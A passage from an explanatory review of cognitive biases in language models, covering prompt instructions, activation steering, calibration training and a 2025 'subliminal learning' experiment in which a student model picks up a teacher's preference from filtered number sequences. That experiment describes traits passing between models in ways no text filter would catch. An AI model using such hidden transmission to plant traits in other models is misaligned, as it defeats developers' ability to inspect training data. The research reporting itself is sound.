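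Another instruction asked the models to answer as they believed most people would. This is known to improve the work of people who label data online, but it had little effect on most of the models' biases. The exception was the bandwagon effect, which was tested with pairs of prompts saying that 80 per cent of people preferred one answer or the other. GPT-3.5 followed the supposed majority in both prompts in 52.4 per cent of pairs without the extra instruction and 95.5 per cent with it. The increase seems to come from following the instruction rather than from greater bias, because a model asked to predict what most people would say should use what the prompt tells it about their views.

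Bini and colleagues found smaller benefits from instructions. Asking models to think of themselves as a rational investor who uses expected utility theory raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preferences and 3.3 points on beliefs, though the increase on beliefs was only weakly significant. Asking them to think like an ordinary investor lowered the share by 3.9 points on preferences.

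More detailed help did no better. On three questions about risk, a four-step guide to calculating expected utility didn't reduce the biases. A summary of the classic research on how people misjudge risk, with an instruction to avoid these mistakes, reduced rational answers by about 29 points. Bini and colleagues blame information overload. The summary may instead have prompted the models to give the typical human answers, since it described at length what people do and the instruction not to do it came only at the end.

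Warning a model about a bias also assumes that the model has it, so a user would have to measure the bias first. If newer models tend toward the reverse of the human framing effect, as Kraishan found, a warning about framing might push them further in the wrong direction. Warnings also look unpromising for self-prediction, since the models in the study by Barkan and colleagues remained overconfident after reading that a false prediction of success would be very costly.

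Researchers can also encourage or suppress a behaviour through activation steering, which, like concept injection, adds patterns to a model's internal activity. Huang and colleagues found that this partly reduced cognitive biases, with trade-offs that varied by family of bias. The method needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial systems.

### Models that learn from other models

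As more training data comes from AI systems, later models could inherit errors from earlier models as well as from people. Marin-Llobet and colleagues write that bias "intensifies across model generations", based on a comparison of newer models with older ones. That comparison can't show whether one generation passed its biases to the next, because much else changed between them.

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues tested this more directly in a 2025 experiment on what they call subliminal learning. They told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then removed anything that wasn't a number and finetuned a copy of the original model on the rest. Training on numbers alone raised how often the copy named the owl as its favourite animal from about 12 per cent to more than 60 per cent.

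The effect mostly disappeared when the student and teacher had different base models. The researchers explain this with a proof that, if the two start from the same parameters, a small step of training on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. A company that trains a new version of its model on an older version's outputs could therefore pass on traits that no filter would find in the text. The experiment didn't test anchoring or overconfidence, but the proof isn't limited to preferences such as a liking for owls.

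If a teacher model's written answers show anchoring or misplaced certainty, a student model can learn these habits as it would from human text, even if the two models don't share a base model. Developers can filter out wrong answers where they have a way to check them, which should remove many errors in mathematics and programming. Filtering forecasts of how long a job will take is harder unless developers also recorded how long the job took.

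A model can also learn good habits from another model. In one version of the mathematics experiment by Damani and colleagues, the small model first learned from 500 discussions of uncertainty by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and then trained with the combined reward. Its calibration error on other subjects was 0.18, compared with 0.25 without the DeepSeek examples. But its accuracy on those subjects was also lower, at 43.8 per cent compared with 50.9, perhaps because the extra training made it forget some of what it knew.

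Self-prediction is a special case because a forecast that is right for a teacher model can be wrong for a student model trained to copy it. Suppose a teacher succeeds at 80 per cent of its tasks and correctly predicts this rate. A smaller student that copies the teacher's forecasts but succeeds at only 50 per cent will be overconfident by 30 percentage points. The student would have to learn its success rate from its own results.
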